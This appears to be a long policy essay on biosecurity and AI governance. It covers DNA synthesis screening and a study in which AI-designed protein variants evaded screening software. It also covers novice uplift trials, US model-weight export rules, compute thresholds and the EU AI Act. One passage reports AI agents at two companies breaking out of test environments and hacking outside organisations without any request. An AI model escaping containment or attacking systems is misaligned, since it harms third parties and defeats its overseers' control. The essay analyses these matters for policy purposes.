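An order of *L* letters contains *L* − *w* + 1 windows of *w* letters, so an order of 1,000 letters contains 801 windows of 200 letters, or 951 windows of 50. Shorter windows catch smaller pieces but raise more false alarms, because living things share ancestors and the same short stretch can turn up in a deadly bacterium and a harmless one. Chance accounts for almost none of these false alarms, since there are 4^50 possible sequences of 50 letters, or about 10^30.

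Someone has to review the false alarms. If a supplier makes $10 on an order and a specialist's review costs $50, each false alarm uses up the profit from five orders, and the burden grows as DNA gets cheaper. In 2009 two large suppliers, GeneArt and DNA2.0, proposed replacing human review with an automatic check against a preselected list of worrying sequences, which they would keep up to date. This would have been faster and cheaper, but critics thought it would catch less than the methods many companies already used. The two firms soon withdrew the proposal. That November they and three other companies founded the International Gene Synthesis Consortium, whose members agree to screen both sequences and customers.

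A badly drafted legal definition can do as much damage as a bad filter. A 2004 American law criminalised making smallpox virus without authorisation, and defined the virus to include anything with more than 85% of its gene sequence. This definition arguably covered vaccinia, the virus in the smallpox vaccine. Epstein and colleagues report that suppliers worried that filling an ordinary order could be a serious crime.

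### Two tests of screening

In a 2024 report, Rey Edison, Shay Toner and Kevin Esvelt of MIT described ordering fragments of the 1918 pandemic flu virus from 38 suppliers, 36 of which sent them. The suppliers broke no law, and making the virus from the fragments would still have taken considerable skill. The test took place before any federal screening requirement was due to take effect, but it showed that a supplier's promise to screen was poor evidence that it would stop an order, which is why later policy puts so much weight on outside testing.

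The second test examined whether screening software catches AI-designed proteins. The software looks for resemblance to known threats, but a protein-design model can generate a protein that might have the same function with a noticeably different sequence. Wittmann and colleagues, a team led from Microsoft, used such models to produce more than 70,000 variants of 72 dangerous proteins and ran them through four screening programs. They reported in *Science* in October 2025 that the programs recognised the originals well but missed many of the variants. After updates, the programs caught about 97% of the variants that the team thought most likely to work.

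The team made none of these proteins, so nobody knows how many of the missed variants would have been harmful. The result also depends on the design models in use at the time, so screening companies will have to repeat the exercise as models improve. The team told the companies about the weakness before publishing, and left the most sensitive data with an international biosecurity organisation that decides who may see it. The American advisory board wanted a similar arrangement for the bird flu papers in 2011, but nobody had set up a way to do it then.

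### The American rules

The United States issued its first guidance for DNA suppliers in 2010 and revised it in 2023. Both versions were voluntary. According to the health department's page on the revised version, ASPR's *Synthetic Nucleic Acid Screening*, everyone who passes on material of concern, including resellers and customers, should check the recipient and keep a record.

Under the White House's *Framework for Nucleic Acid Synthesis Screening* (OSTP, 2024), which followed from President Biden's executive order on AI, scientists with federal funding would have to buy only from suppliers that screened. *A risk-based framework to guide oversight of nucleic acid constructs* describes the framework's two stages. From April 2025, suppliers were to screen stretches of 200 letters against lists of controlled organisms and toxins. From October 2026, they were to screen stretches of 50, look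 for dangerous sequences from unlisted organisms and try to spot orders whose pieces could be joined.

The second stage never arrived in that form. In May 2025 President Trump ordered a replacement within 90 days, and the White House published it on 5 November 2026, about 15 months late. NTI's *New U.S. DNA screening policy covers federal grantees. What about everyone else?* describes the main changes. (NTI is the Nuclear Threat Initiative, an American nonprofit that campaigns for screening laws.)

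Federally funded scientists must now buy synthetic DNA and RNA, and the benchtop machines that make them, only from certified suppliers. Those suppliers must screen orders of 50 letters or more with software that the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) has verified. They must also confirm customers' identities, report suspicious orders to the authorities and keep their records for at least eight years. NIST will send them test orders, so certification will no longer depend on suppliers' own assurances. New benchtop machines must block any job that verified software has not approved. A scientist who breaks the rules can lose federal funding for up to five years, and the violation can count against the whole institution. The policy takes full effect in October 2027.

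*美国出台监管合成DNA的新规定* (王, 2026) quotes several experts on the new US rules for synthetic DNA. Kevin Esvelt welcomed the rules but noted that they don't require anyone to screen pieces under 50 letters. Gigi Gronvall of Johns Hopkins University pointed out that the rules exempt machines already in laboratories. The government encourages manufacturers to take old machines back but does not require it. Drew Endy of Stanford University doubted that NIST would get the money for so much work in so little time.

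The largest gap in screening is among customers without federal funding. *Biosecurity in the age of synthetic nucleic acids* cites estimates that federally funded organisations make up about three-quarters of American customers for synthetic DNA. A supplier that serves only the other quarter has little reason to pay for screening. Only Congress can close this gap. Senators Tom Cotton and Amy Klobuchar introduced a bill in January 2026 that would require private companies to screen, and the House has its own bill. Neither had become law by November, when NTI urged lawmakers to combine them.

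### Europe and the rest of the market

Mehta and Hopkins (2026), in *Nucleic acid synthesis screening at an inflection point*, compare the American approach with those of other countries.

| Place | Who has to screen | Penalty | Position in late 2026 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| United States | Suppliers that want federally funded customers | Loss of research funding for the customer | Policy issued in November 2026, fully in force in October 2027 |
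| United Kingdom | Nobody; the government recommends it | None | Voluntary guidance since October 2024 |
| European Union | Every business selling or making synthetic DNA in the EU | Up to 5% of annual global revenue | Proposed in December 2025, adoption expected in 2027 |
| New Zealand | Private suppliers | For regulators to settle | Bill stalled over its rules on genetic modification |
| China | Nobody under a national rule | None | Some large suppliers screen voluntarily |

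The EU rules would be the strictest, because they would apply to the supplier whoever the customer is, but they are still only a proposal. There is also an international technical standard for screening, ISO 20688-2:2024, but *Compounding asymmetries in nucleic acid synthesis screening* notes that no country has to adopt it.

American customers can still influence foreign suppliers because they buy 30–40% of the world's synthetic DNA, and a company that wants to keep them has to meet American conditions. Mehta and Hopkins think rules for the whole American market could reduce the risk from roughly half of all orders worldwide. The present policy reaches less than that. If the three-quarters of American customers it applies to also do three-quarters of the American buying, it directly covers 22–30% of the world market.

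Market share also overstates the protection, because people planning an attack would not choose suppliers at random. Monrad, Janika and Tessa (2026), in *Our work to secure the bioscience supply chain*, written for the funder Sentinel Bio, set targets for 2030 that take this into account. They want more than 80% of suppliers to screen, 90% to recognise dangerous sequences in realistic tests, and outsiders to be unable to tell which suppliers are lax. The last target is important because buyers who can't identify lax suppliers have to guess. If one supplier in ten fails and a buyer tries five at random, the chance of finding at least one that fails is 41% (1 − 0.9^5). But each of the other attempts could lead to a report to the FBI, and under the new American policy both suppliers and the operators of screening software will send such reports.

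Many of the companies that would bear the cost of a screening law want one. An open letter of June 2026 called for mandatory screening, and FAI's *In Support of Mandatory Nucleic Acid Synthesis Screening and Recordkeeping* (2026) lists among its signatories the heads of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Microsoft AI, and leaders of American DNA manufacturers. The AI companies have an obvious interest in controls on another industry's products. The manufacturers' support is more telling, though those that already screen also have a commercial motive, since they would like their competitors to pay for screening too. AEI's *Why Universal Gene Synthesis Screening Protects American Biotech* presents this as a benefit, arguing that a law would give compliant firms an advantage. Mehta and Hopkins warn that large suppliers, which can afford compliance more easily, could use the rules to keep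 small ones out.

### How much models help a beginner

Both controls matter more if AI lets people do things they could not have done with a search engine, an improvement researchers call uplift. The best laboratory evidence comes from *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026). The study randomly assigned 153 people with little or no laboratory experience, most of them undergraduates, to work with or without AI. Both groups could use the internet, but only the 77 people in the AI group could also use language models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI. The other group had 76 people.

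The participants worked alone in a laboratory in Cambridge, Massachusetts, for up to 39 four-hour sessions in the summer of 2025. Their five tasks stood in for building a virus from its genetic sequence, but used a harmless virus common in gene therapy. Nobody taught them the methods or told them which materials to use. The developers' filters for dangerous biology were off. The staff who judged the results did not know which group a sample came from.

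The main measure was whether a participant completed three central tasks: growing cells, assembling pieces of DNA and producing the virus. Four people in the AI group did so (5.2%), compared with five in the internet group (6.6%). More of the AI group succeeded at growing cells (69% compared with 55%), but the difference narrowly missed the usual standard for statistical significance. The AI group was also ahead at 21 of the 22 steps the researchers tracked. In an analysis planned afterwards, the researchers pooled all five tasks and estimated that AI made success on a typical task about 1.4 times as likely, with a plausible range from 0.74 to 2.62.

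So few people finished that the main comparison could easily have missed a real effect. The team had expected 19% of the internet group and 40% of the AI group to succeed. At the observed success rates, the trial had only a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds, so the lack of a significant difference is weak evidence that the groups did not differ. The pooled estimate is more useful, and it makes a very large benefit from those models unlikely.

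The result is partly explained by the models often giving wrong DNA sequences and recommending the wrong materials, mistakes that beginners could not spot. Both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single model, probably because video makes it easier to learn what healthy cells look like. Two-fifths of the AI group also never showed a model a picture of their work. However, the trial supplied the laboratory and materials and let people do the tasks separately, so even the few who finished had not shown that they could make a virus on their own.

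Computer-based studies have found much larger effects. In *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (2026), 10 people without a scientific background answered written questions and 47 with scientific training and programming experience did longer computer tasks. Those with access to models were about four times as accurate as those with only the internet. In December 2025 AISI reported that AI made non-experts almost five times as likely to write a workable plan for recreating a virus. In an earlier, small trial by Anthropic, people planned how to acquire a biological weapon, and those with Claude Opus 4 did about 2.5 times as well as those without it. Anthropic released the model in May 2025 with stronger safeguards because it "could not rule out" that the model would significantly help people with basic scientific training.

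These results are consistent with the laboratory trial if AI makes planning easier but doesn't help with handling cells and liquids. That would be reassuring only while beginners struggle with laboratory work. Hong and colleagues warn against treating their estimate as a worst case, because models, the software around them and people's skill in using them are all improving. Participants mostly used models such as OpenAI's o3 and Claude Opus 4, since GPT-5 arrived only in the last weeks of the study. All of these models are now more than a year old.

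There is already some evidence that models have improved at the task where they did worst. In December 2025 OpenAI reported that GPT-5 had suggested changes to a standard method of assembling and copying DNA that made it 79 times as efficient in a harmless test system. A model from the end of the trial could therefore improve on an expert's method, when a few months earlier the participants' models had often failed to name the right ingredients. Trained scientists carried out the work, so the result doesn't show that a beginner could have done the same.

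## Controlling model weights: the US rule of January 2025 and its repeal

General-purpose AI has no physical step like DNA synthesis at which a supplier can check an order, but a new owner does need a copy of the weights to run the model. In January 2025 the US government announced that companies would need a licence to send the weights of the most advanced closed models abroad. It never enforced the requirement and repealed it in November 2026.

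*Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (2025) explains why BIS wanted to control weights. A model without trained weights produces meaningless output. Competitors can often find a model's general design in published papers or work it out, but training their own weights takes thousands of advanced chips running for several months. Few companies can afford this, and those that can guard the results closely. A company can also log a transfer of weights, whereas a customer's intentions are hard to establish.

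Model weights are hard to control because the file is easy to move. A hypothetical model with a trillion weights, each stored in two bytes, takes up two terabytes. That fits on a portable drive, and a one-gigabit-per-second internet connection could send it abroad in about four and a half hours. BIS worried that a terrorist group that obtained the weights once could keep the model's full abilities permanently.

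### NTIA's advice on open weights

In its July 2024 report, NTIA considered whether the government should restrict the publication of model weights, monitor the risks, or leave developers alone and perhaps even subsidise open models. It recommended monitoring, in which the government would collect and evaluate evidence about the most capable models and be ready to impose restrictions if the risks grew.

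NTIA's chapter *Restrict the Availability of Model Weights For Dual-Use Foundation Models* identifies models trained on biological data as the strongest case for restriction, because they could make it easier to design a weapon. Restrictions could also keep rival countries from building on American work. But they would make it harder for outside researchers to study the models' safety, and could drive investment and talent to countries with looser rules. If those countries kept publishing similar models, the risk would remain.

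NTIA also warned that a badly chosen threshold would miss some harms. For example, people make sexual images of children and non-consenting adults with image generators that are too small to count as dual-use foundation models.

Monitoring also has drawbacks, since the government needs experts in many fields and companies may have to disclose commercial secrets. NTIA still preferred monitoring to a hands-off policy, which would leave officials unable to understand the risks or respond to them. The recommendation was reasonable given the evidence available in 2024, but it depended on officials noticing a dangerous model before its developer released it.

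Any restriction on publishing would also have faced a constitutional challenge. The Abundance Institute, an American policy group, told NTIA that the First Amendment protects the publication of weights because they communicate information to a computer much as object code does. The encryption cases of the 1990s never settled whether the First Amendment protects object code, which weakens the argument. Alan Rozenshtein, a law professor, argued that there is no general First Amendment right to distribute weights.

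### What the January 2025 rule covered

The new rule, usually called the AI Diffusion Rule, dealt mostly with exports of advanced chips. Its control on weights was a new entry on the Commerce Control List, numbered 4E091. To find out whether it needed a licence, a company would have had to answer four questions:

1. Has the developer published the weights? If so, the company needs no licence.
2. Did training take at least 10^26 operations? The total includes later fine-tuning but not the work of collecting and preparing data. Below that number, the company needs no licence.
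3. Did training take fewer operations than a developer would need to match the best open-weight model on widely used benchmarks? If so, the company needs no licence.
4. Where is the recipient's ultimate parent company based? If it is in the United States or one of 18 favoured places, including Britain, Japan and Taiwan, the company needs no licence, provided that the weights go to a secure facility outside China, Macau and other places under an American arms embargo. For other recipients it needs a licence, which BIS would normally refuse.

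The 18 did not include India, Israel or Poland. An American developer could have stored its weights in its own secure data centre in India, but could not have given them to an Indian bank to run on the bank's own computers. The bank could still have used the model online, because the rule placed no new limits on API access. (The government took a very different approach in June 2026, when it ordered Anthropic to bar foreigners from two models.)

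The rule also made an exception for deemed exports, allowing companies based in the United States or the 18 favoured places to give foreign employees access to the weights without a licence. This left an obvious route for theft, but American AI companies employ many foreign researchers and would have struggled to work without them.

BIS also claimed authority over some models made abroad. For example, a Brazilian company that trained a closed model above the threshold in São Paulo on Nvidia chips would have needed an American licence to send the weights to a partner in Argentina. BIS reasoned that training on this scale required advanced chips, and that many foreign developers used chips made with American technology.

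This would have been hard to enforce. Companies usually keep their training totals secret, and the rule let exporters classify their own models. BIS advised cloud companies to ask questions when the American subsidiary of a company based outside the favoured places rented enough computing power to train a controlled model, but a foreign developer with its own data centre would have had little reason to disclose its total.

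BIS chose 10^26 because less heavily trained models were already stored around the world and available from foreign suppliers. Its experts expected the next generation to make it much easier for people to do things that threatened national security. Taken together, the second and third questions gave this threshold:

> licence threshold = the larger of 10^26 operations and the number needed to match the best open-weight model

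If matching the best open model took 3 × 10^26 operations, the threshold would rise to 3 × 10^26. If better methods later cut the computation needed to 3 × 10^25, the threshold would fall only to 10^26. The formula could relax the control automatically, but lowering the threshold below 10^26 would have required a new rule.

### The exemption for published weights

BIS had little practical choice but to exempt published weights. Export law already excluded most published information, and nobody can take back a file that thousands of people have downloaded. In the 1990s, the government had refused to apply this exclusion to encryption software and spent years defending that decision in court.

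BIS justified the exemption by saying that the benefits of open weights outweighed the risks "for now". It did not say that the law required the exemption. Small companies had used open models to build translation tools, for example, and independent researchers had used them to study safety. BIS also knew of no open-weight model trained on more than 10^26 operations, so the exemption gave up little control at first.

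The exemption for published weights created a perverse incentive. A developer that wanted to give a closed model's weights to an Indian hospital would have needed a licence and would probably not have got one. It could have avoided the licence requirement by publishing the weights, but then the Chinese army could have downloaded them too. The rule restricted private transfers to known customers more tightly than public release, even though private transfers are safer.

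This incentive was probably weak for companies that earn most of their revenue from API access, since publishing the weights would give away their main product. It would have mattered more to a company that makes its money from advertising or chips and benefits when more people use AI. The rule was never enforced, so there is no evidence of how developers would have responded.

The exemption also affected closed models, because each stronger open release could raise the threshold for controlling them. BIS argued that nobody would bother to steal a closed model when a more capable one was free. This is the marginal-risk argument again, and it has the same problem of a moving baseline. A foreign developer could have loosened the American control by publishing a stronger open model.

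### From non-enforcement to repeal

Companies had until 15 May 2025 to comply with most of the rule. On 13 May, after protests from the industry and allied governments, the Commerce Department announced that it would not enforce the rule. The department called the policy "ill-conceived and counterproductive" and promised a replacement.

The announcement did not repeal the rule, which stayed in the Code of Federal Regulations. The department's press release was inconsistent, describing the rescission as "announced" in the web version and "initiated" in the PDF.

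A year after the announcement, the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits the government for Congress, concluded in *Applicability of the Congressional Review Act* (2026) that the decision not to enforce the rule was itself a rule, so the department should have submitted it to Congress. Congress could then have voted to reject it. The department replied that it had only explained how it would use its discretion. GAO rejected this because the announcement suspended the requirements for everyone, but agreed that the planned repeal was not yet final.

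BIS removed 4E091, the control on model weights, along with most of the AI Diffusion Rule, on 19 November 2026. The control had existed for 22 months, but no one ever had to comply with it, so its benefits and drawbacks remain almost entirely hypothetical. However, *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), a guide to the repeal by the law firm Morrison Foerster, notes that companies were left unsure which parts of the old rule still applied.

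### From weights to chips

The rule that removed 4E091 also introduced a control on chips in data centres. Chinese companies had been able to rent advanced American chips in third countries without importing them. BIS (2026) said the new rule would stop companies from using remote access to get around existing restrictions on chip exports.

A seller now needs a licence if it knows that its chips will go into a data centre that provides "significant" computing power to companies headquartered, or with an ultimate parent headquartered, in China, Macau or another arms-embargoed place. The threshold for "significant" is 12 million units of total processing performance, a measure that combines a chip's speed with the size of the numbers it handles. This is roughly 760 Nvidia H100 chips. Data centres that share work over a network count as one.

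The control also applies if the customers change after the sale. Operators that already served Chinese companies above the threshold have 90 days, until 17 February 2027, to get a licence or "face future export restrictions".

This moves the control from the finished model to the equipment used to train and run it. Chips are easier to control than weights in that they cannot be copied and sent over the internet. A data-centre operator also deals with its customers continuously, so it can cut off one who turns out to be a problem, as the owner of a closed model can close an account.

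But the new rule requires companies to know much more about their customers. The operator has to find out who ultimately owns a customer, and the chip seller has to know what the operator plans to do. A Chinese company could try to hide behind a subsidiary with unclear ownership, as some spyware firms did. It could also rent smaller amounts of computing power from several unconnected operators, which works much better for running a finished model than for training a large one.

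The location of a company's headquarters is also a poor guide to the harm it might do. A Chinese hospital network that wants to rent a large cluster for medical research can trigger the same licence requirement as a weapons laboratory. The control makes more sense as a way to slow China's development of AI in general than as a way to prevent particular kinds of misuse.

A chip control may make it harder for a Chinese company to train a competing model, but it doesn't stop someone from stealing or sending the weights of an American one, which 4E091 was meant to prevent. Those weights are no longer on the control list, so their protection depends mainly on the companies' own security and on laws against theft.

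### How quickly a compute threshold goes out of date

The threshold of 10^26 operations would have become outdated even if BIS had enforced it. BIS justified using compute by citing a consensus that more training improves performance if the model's architecture stays the same. But developers constantly improve architectures and training methods, so they can reach the same ability with fewer operations.

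In December 2026 Anthropic's co-founder Sam McCandlish said that most of the Claude models the company released that year, including some that advanced the state of the art, had been trained with fewer than 10^26 operations, according to a Chinese news report, IT之家's *Anthropic称今年多数Claude模型训练算力低于10²⁶FLOPs* (2026). If 4E091 had still been in force, Anthropic would not have needed a licence under it to send those models' weights abroad.

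There may be important exceptions. In a comment on backslashN (2026), *backslashN's Shortform*, a post on the forum LessWrong, Vladimir Nesov pointed out that Anthropic's strongest models, Mythos and Fable, may have been trained with more than 10^26 operations. If so, the threshold would still have covered the models that mattered most for hacking. Outsiders cannot check, because Anthropic has not published a figure for each model.

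Since June 2026 Anthropic has recommended regulating large developers above a threshold of 10^25 floating-point operations of training compute, the level at which the EU AI Act already imposes extra duties. McCandlish said this would probably affect Anthropic more than most of its competitors because its training is more efficient. That makes the proposal more credible, though the claim about efficiency also flatters Anthropic.

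How long would the lower threshold last? If the compute needed for a given level of ability falls by a factor of *r* each year, then after *t* years

> operations needed = 10^26 / *r*^*t*

*A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025), which combines results from many tests on a single scale, estimates that efficiency improves about sixfold a year. At that rate, developers could match a model trained with 10^26 operations using 1.7 × 10^25 after one year and 2.8 × 10^24 after two. By the time BIS removed 4E091, they would have needed only about 3.7 × 10^24 operations to match a 10^26-operation model from the month BIS issued the rule.

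Other estimates vary widely. *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025), from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, an American nonprofit, cites an earlier estimate of threefold a year, based on data from 2012 to 2023. Its own estimate for 2023 to 2025 is 16- to 60-fold a year.

| Yearly gain in efficiency | Operations needed after one year | After two years | Time until 10^25 is enough |
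| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 3-fold | 3.3 × 10^25 | 1.1 × 10^25 | 25 months |
| 6-fold | 1.7 × 10^25 | 2.8 × 10^24 | 15 months |
| 16-fold | 6.3 × 10^24 | 3.9 × 10^23 | 10 months |
| 60-fold | 1.7 × 10^24 | 2.8 × 10^22 | 7 months |

A reader of *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress* on LessWrong objected that the highest estimates depend on models such as Grok 3 and Llama 3.1-405B, whose developers had used a great deal of compute to make up for inefficient methods, so later developers could match them with much less. The objection is a good reason not to expect 60-fold gains every year, especially if the leading models are already efficient. But a regulator who wants to know how soon other developers can reach a dangerous ability should still care about catching up, even if the earlier models' inefficiency made it easier.

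A single yearly rate also oversimplifies, because some improvements help large training runs much more than small ones. Davidson (2026), in *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?*, uses made-up numbers to illustrate this with mixture of experts, a widely used design in which only part of the model processes each piece of text. In the example, the design makes training 1.1 times as efficient at 10^20 operations and four times as efficient at 10^25. Small developers may therefore catch up more slowly than the table suggests.

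Even so, if the compute needed to match a given model falls sixfold a year, cutting the threshold to 10^25 gives regulators only about 15 months before developers can match the original 10^26 model while staying below the new threshold. A regulator could keep lowering the threshold, but each cut would also cover more small developers and more models that pose little danger.

Some AI researchers have proposed measuring the model itself. *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026) discusses a suggestion by OpenAI's chief scientist that companies agree to voluntary limits based on pretraining loss, which measures how well a model predicts text after the first stage of training. A better training method lowers the loss, so this measure would catch improvements that a count of operations misses. But it doesn't measure what models learn in the later stage, when companies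 teach them to write code and solve scientific problems, among other things, so two models with the same loss could differ greatly in their ability to break into a network. Tests like AISI's measure that ability directly, but they cost more and someone has to keep making them harder.

Efficiency gains also weaken the new chip rule. If each H100 performs about 4 × 10^14 useful operations per second, 760 of them would need more than ten years to perform 10^26 operations. After a sixfold gain in efficiency, they could produce an equally capable model in about 21 months, and after a second such gain, in three and a half months. Restricting chips may slow those gains somewhat, because researchers need computing power to test new methods. But BIS will have to keep lowering the 12 million figure for the rule to prevent in 2028 what it prevents now.

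## Rules for models and rules for uses: the EU AI Act and California's laws

The American control on weights limited who abroad could hold a model. Lawmakers regulating AI sold at home can put duties on the model or on what people do with it, and the EU's AI Act does both. California's legislature tried to regulate the largest models in 2024 and, after a veto, passed a law in 2025 that puts most of its duties on large developers.

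### The argument for regulating uses

Howard (2023), in *AI Safety and the Age of Dislightenment*, argued that governments should regulate how people use AI and leave its development alone. The argument has four premises:

- Harm arises in use. A model only turns one set of numbers into another, so it cannot hurt anyone until somebody connects it to a system that can act.
- The maker of a general-purpose model cannot foresee every use. Engler (2022), in *To Regulate General Purpose AI, Make the Model Move*, pointed out that one language model might search legal documents, write advertisements and grade essays, and that good design can't make it safe and fair at all of them.
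- Weights copy freely. A company can keep the public behind a restricted service, but thieves and rich rivals will get a full model anyway, so the restriction concentrates power without preventing misuse.
- Sector law already exists. Regulators of medicine, lending and employment know their fields. Wang, Selbst and colleagues (2026), in *Distinguishing Task-Specific and General-Purpose AI in Regulation*, argue that rules should follow the use, because a model that writes children's stories raises different concerns from one that drafts legal documents.

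Events in the summer of 2026 are strong evidence against the claim that developing a model cannot be harmful. *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that AI agents at the two companies broke out of test environments and hacked other organisations. OpenAI's models breached Hugging Face, a site that hosts AI models, and Anthropic's Claude attacked three organisations. No customer had asked the models to do this. Howard could answer that running a model in a test is already a use. But then a rule on uses has to apply inside the developer's laboratory, which leaves little distinction between use and development.

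A developer also doesn't need to foresee every use of a model to test for a few disastrous ones. Nobody can guarantee that a model will grade essays fairly in every school, but AISI can measure whether it breaks into a hardened network. Wang and colleagues object that tests of general-purpose models often bear little relation to real tasks, which leaves regulators relying on features such as training compute that are easy to measure but are poor indicators of harm. Their objection is strong against a rule meant to cover every application but weaker against a rule about hacking, because the tester can specify the task and build a realistic version of it.

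Model weights are easy to copy, which is at least as much of a problem for rules on uses as for rules on models. Regulators of applications won't notice what someone does at home with a downloaded model, which is a reason to test it before release. Howard's worry about concentrated power is harder to answer. In 2023 Howard thought a rival could train a model for about $100 million. By 2025 the cost was hundreds of millions or billions of dollars, which makes developers easier to regulate but leaves fewer of them.

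The argument for relying on sector law fails in the most serious cases. A company that supplies hospitals will register its product, keep records and admit inspectors so that it can keep selling to hospitals, but someone planning a mass killing will not register a high-risk application. Murder is already illegal, and the threat of prison does little to deter a person who expects to die in the attack. Suing the attacker afterwards achieves little if they have no money. Stopping such a person requires controls that can work without their cooperation, such as a model's refusal or a DNA company's check on an order. Engler, who wanted developers to hand their models over to companies using them for high-risk purposes, conceded that this would do nothing about malicious use and would probably make it slightly worse.

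Howard proposed one control that could stop an attacker, which was to secure dangerous equipment, such as DNA printers, instead of the world's computers. This would not stop a hacker, who needs only a computer and an internet connection.

Rules on uses can also go wrong among honest companies. The computer scientists Laufer, Kleinberg and Heidari built a mathematical model in which an AI developer and a second company that adapts its product each decide how much to spend on safety. One of them explains the result in Fast Company Middle East's *Should AI companies be able to outsource safety?* Suppose, with made-up numbers, that the developer contributes 6 units of safety and the second company 4, so the product scores 10. The government then requires the second company to sell nothing below 9. The developer knows that the second company must make up any shortfall, so it cuts its contribution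 to 3, and the second company raises its to 6. The product now scores 9, which is legal but less safe than before. Well-chosen requirements on both companies avoided this in the model and sometimes left both better off. The model is theoretical and doesn't measure any actual law, but it is a good reason not to regulate applications alone.

### How the EU AI Act does both

The AI Act became law in August 2024. It bans a few practices, such as social scoring, and sets requirements for high-risk uses and for general-purpose models.

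| What the Act covers | What brings it under the rules | Main duties | Enforceable from |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Stand-alone high-risk systems | A listed use, such as hiring, education, border control or policing | Manage risks, keep records, provide for human oversight, pass an assessment before sale | 2 December 2027 |
| High-risk systems in regulated products | A safety role in a product such as a medical device | The same | 2 August 2028 |
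| General-purpose models | Ability to do a wide range of tasks | Document the model, inform companies that build on it, respect copyright, summarise the training content | 2 August 2026 |
| General-purpose models with systemic risk | High-impact capabilities, presumed above 10^25 training operations | All of the above, plus adversarial testing, risk reduction, incident reports and cybersecurity | 2 August 2026 |

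The Act's list of high-risk uses covers things that lawful organisations do and is meant to prevent discrimination and accidents. It does not include hacking or weapon-making. The Act deals with catastrophic misuse through the duties for models with systemic risk. Developers can show that they comply with these duties by following a voluntary code of practice, under which they assess four risks in particular: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; cyberattacks; loss of control over the model; and harmful manipulation.

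The 10^25 threshold is more flexible than the American one for model weights. According to the AI Act Service Desk's *Article 51*, a model above the threshold is presumed to have high-impact capabilities, but its developer can try to rebut the presumption. The European Commission can also designate a model trained with less compute, on its own initiative or after an alert from its scientific panel. This power could cover an efficient model that falls below the threshold, if the Commission learns what the model can do. The Commission must amend the threshold when technical progress requires it, but the figure was still 10^25 in the July 2026 text.

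Developers of open-source models get a partial exemption. Under Article 53, they don't have to write the technical documentation or the information for other companies if they publish the weights and let people use, change and share the model. They still need a copyright policy and a summary of the training content. The exemption doesn't apply to models with systemic risk. The Act doesn't forbid publishing the weights of such a model, but the developer has to assess and reduce the risks, and can do most of this only before release.

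Armies and intelligence services are largely outside the Act. Mishcon de Reya's *Article 2* gives the text, which excludes AI systems sold or used "exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes". The Act does not cover a government's use of AI to choose military targets. If a developer sells one model to hospitals and to an army, it keeps its duties for the model, and only the army's system is exempt. Verfassungsblog, a forum for constitutional lawyers, notes that national security is hard to separate from public security. The Act treats policing as a high-risk use but excludes intelligence work, so a tool for tracking terrorist suspects could be either high-risk or exempt.

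### One model's route through the Act

Suppose that a French company trains a language model with 3 × 10^25 operations and publishes the weights:

1. The company can tell from its training plan that the model will pass 10^25. Mishcon de Reya's *Recital 112* says it should notify the AI Office, the part of the Commission that supervises models, within two weeks of knowing this. It then has to test the model and reduce the risks, even though the weights will be open.
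2. A hospital supplier fine-tunes the model on medical records, using 10^22 operations. According to BDO's *Navigating the AI Act*, the Commission treats a company as the provider of a modified model only if it used more than a third of the original compute. A third of 3 × 10^25 is 10^25, and the supplier used a thousandth of that, so it takes on none of the duties for models.
3. The supplier sells the result as software that decides which emergency patients doctors should see first. Emergency triage is on the high-risk list, so from December 2027 the supplier will have the duties of a high-risk provider.
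4. A hospital technician gets the software to write an attack on another clinic's network. The attack is a crime, but it isn't a high-risk use, so it triggers no new duties. The supplier and the developer may each have to report a serious incident. The Commission can order the developer to reduce the risk or withdraw the model, but the copies that people have downloaded will go on working.

The third step would go differently if the supplier had started from a finished product, such as a general-purpose chatbot, and given it a high-risk purpose. AI Act Service Desk's *Article 25* makes the supplier the provider of the high-risk system and requires the original provider to help with documents, known failures and technical access. The original provider doesn't have this duty if it clearly said that nobody should turn its product into a high-risk system. A sentence in the terms of use could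 therefore leave a hospital supplier with full responsibility for a product it didn't make. The article also requires a written agreement between a high-risk provider and whoever supplies its general-purpose model, even if the model is open-source. It is unclear how that would work for a model that anyone can download anonymously.

The one-third rule spares honest suppliers from repeating the developer's tests after every small change. But it works poorly against misuse, because removing a model's safeguards takes a tiny fraction of the original compute. The Commission could still argue that a stripped model is a new one, since the underlying criterion is whether the change materially affects the model's generality, capabilities or systemic risk, but it would also have to find the person who posted it.

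### Delays and enforcement

The Commission proposed the Act in 2021 as a law about uses, and legislators later added most of the rules for general-purpose models. By December 2026 the rules for models were in force, but most of the rules for high-risk uses were not. In July 2025 the heads of more than 40 European companies, including Airbus and the AI developer Mistral, had asked for a two-year pause. An amending law, the Digital Omnibus on AI, took effect on 27 July 2026, six days before the high-risk duties were due to apply, and postponed them to the dates in the table. According to White & Case's *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act*, the stated reason was that many of the technical standards companies need in order to comply were unfinished.

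National regulators weren't ready either. *欧盟AI监管进入“实质执法”阶段* (高, 2026) reports that only eight of the 27 member states had named a contact point for enforcement by March 2026, seven months after the deadline.

The amendments also narrowed the definition of a safety component and gave the AI Office more power over some AI systems. They added a ban, effective 2 December 2026, on AI systems that make sexual images of children or of identifiable people without consent. Because the ban targets a use, it also covers the small image generators that NTIA worried a threshold would miss.

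The Commission has had the power to enforce the rules for models since 2 August 2026. It can demand information and access, order a developer to reduce risks, restrict or recall a model, and impose fines of up to 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. It can also fine a developer for a false or incomplete answer to a request. *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* (Mätzler) dates the first formal requests to 24 August. *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf* (Cornelißen, 2026) reports that they went to more than 30 providers, mainly ones that were not already in informal contact with the AI Office.

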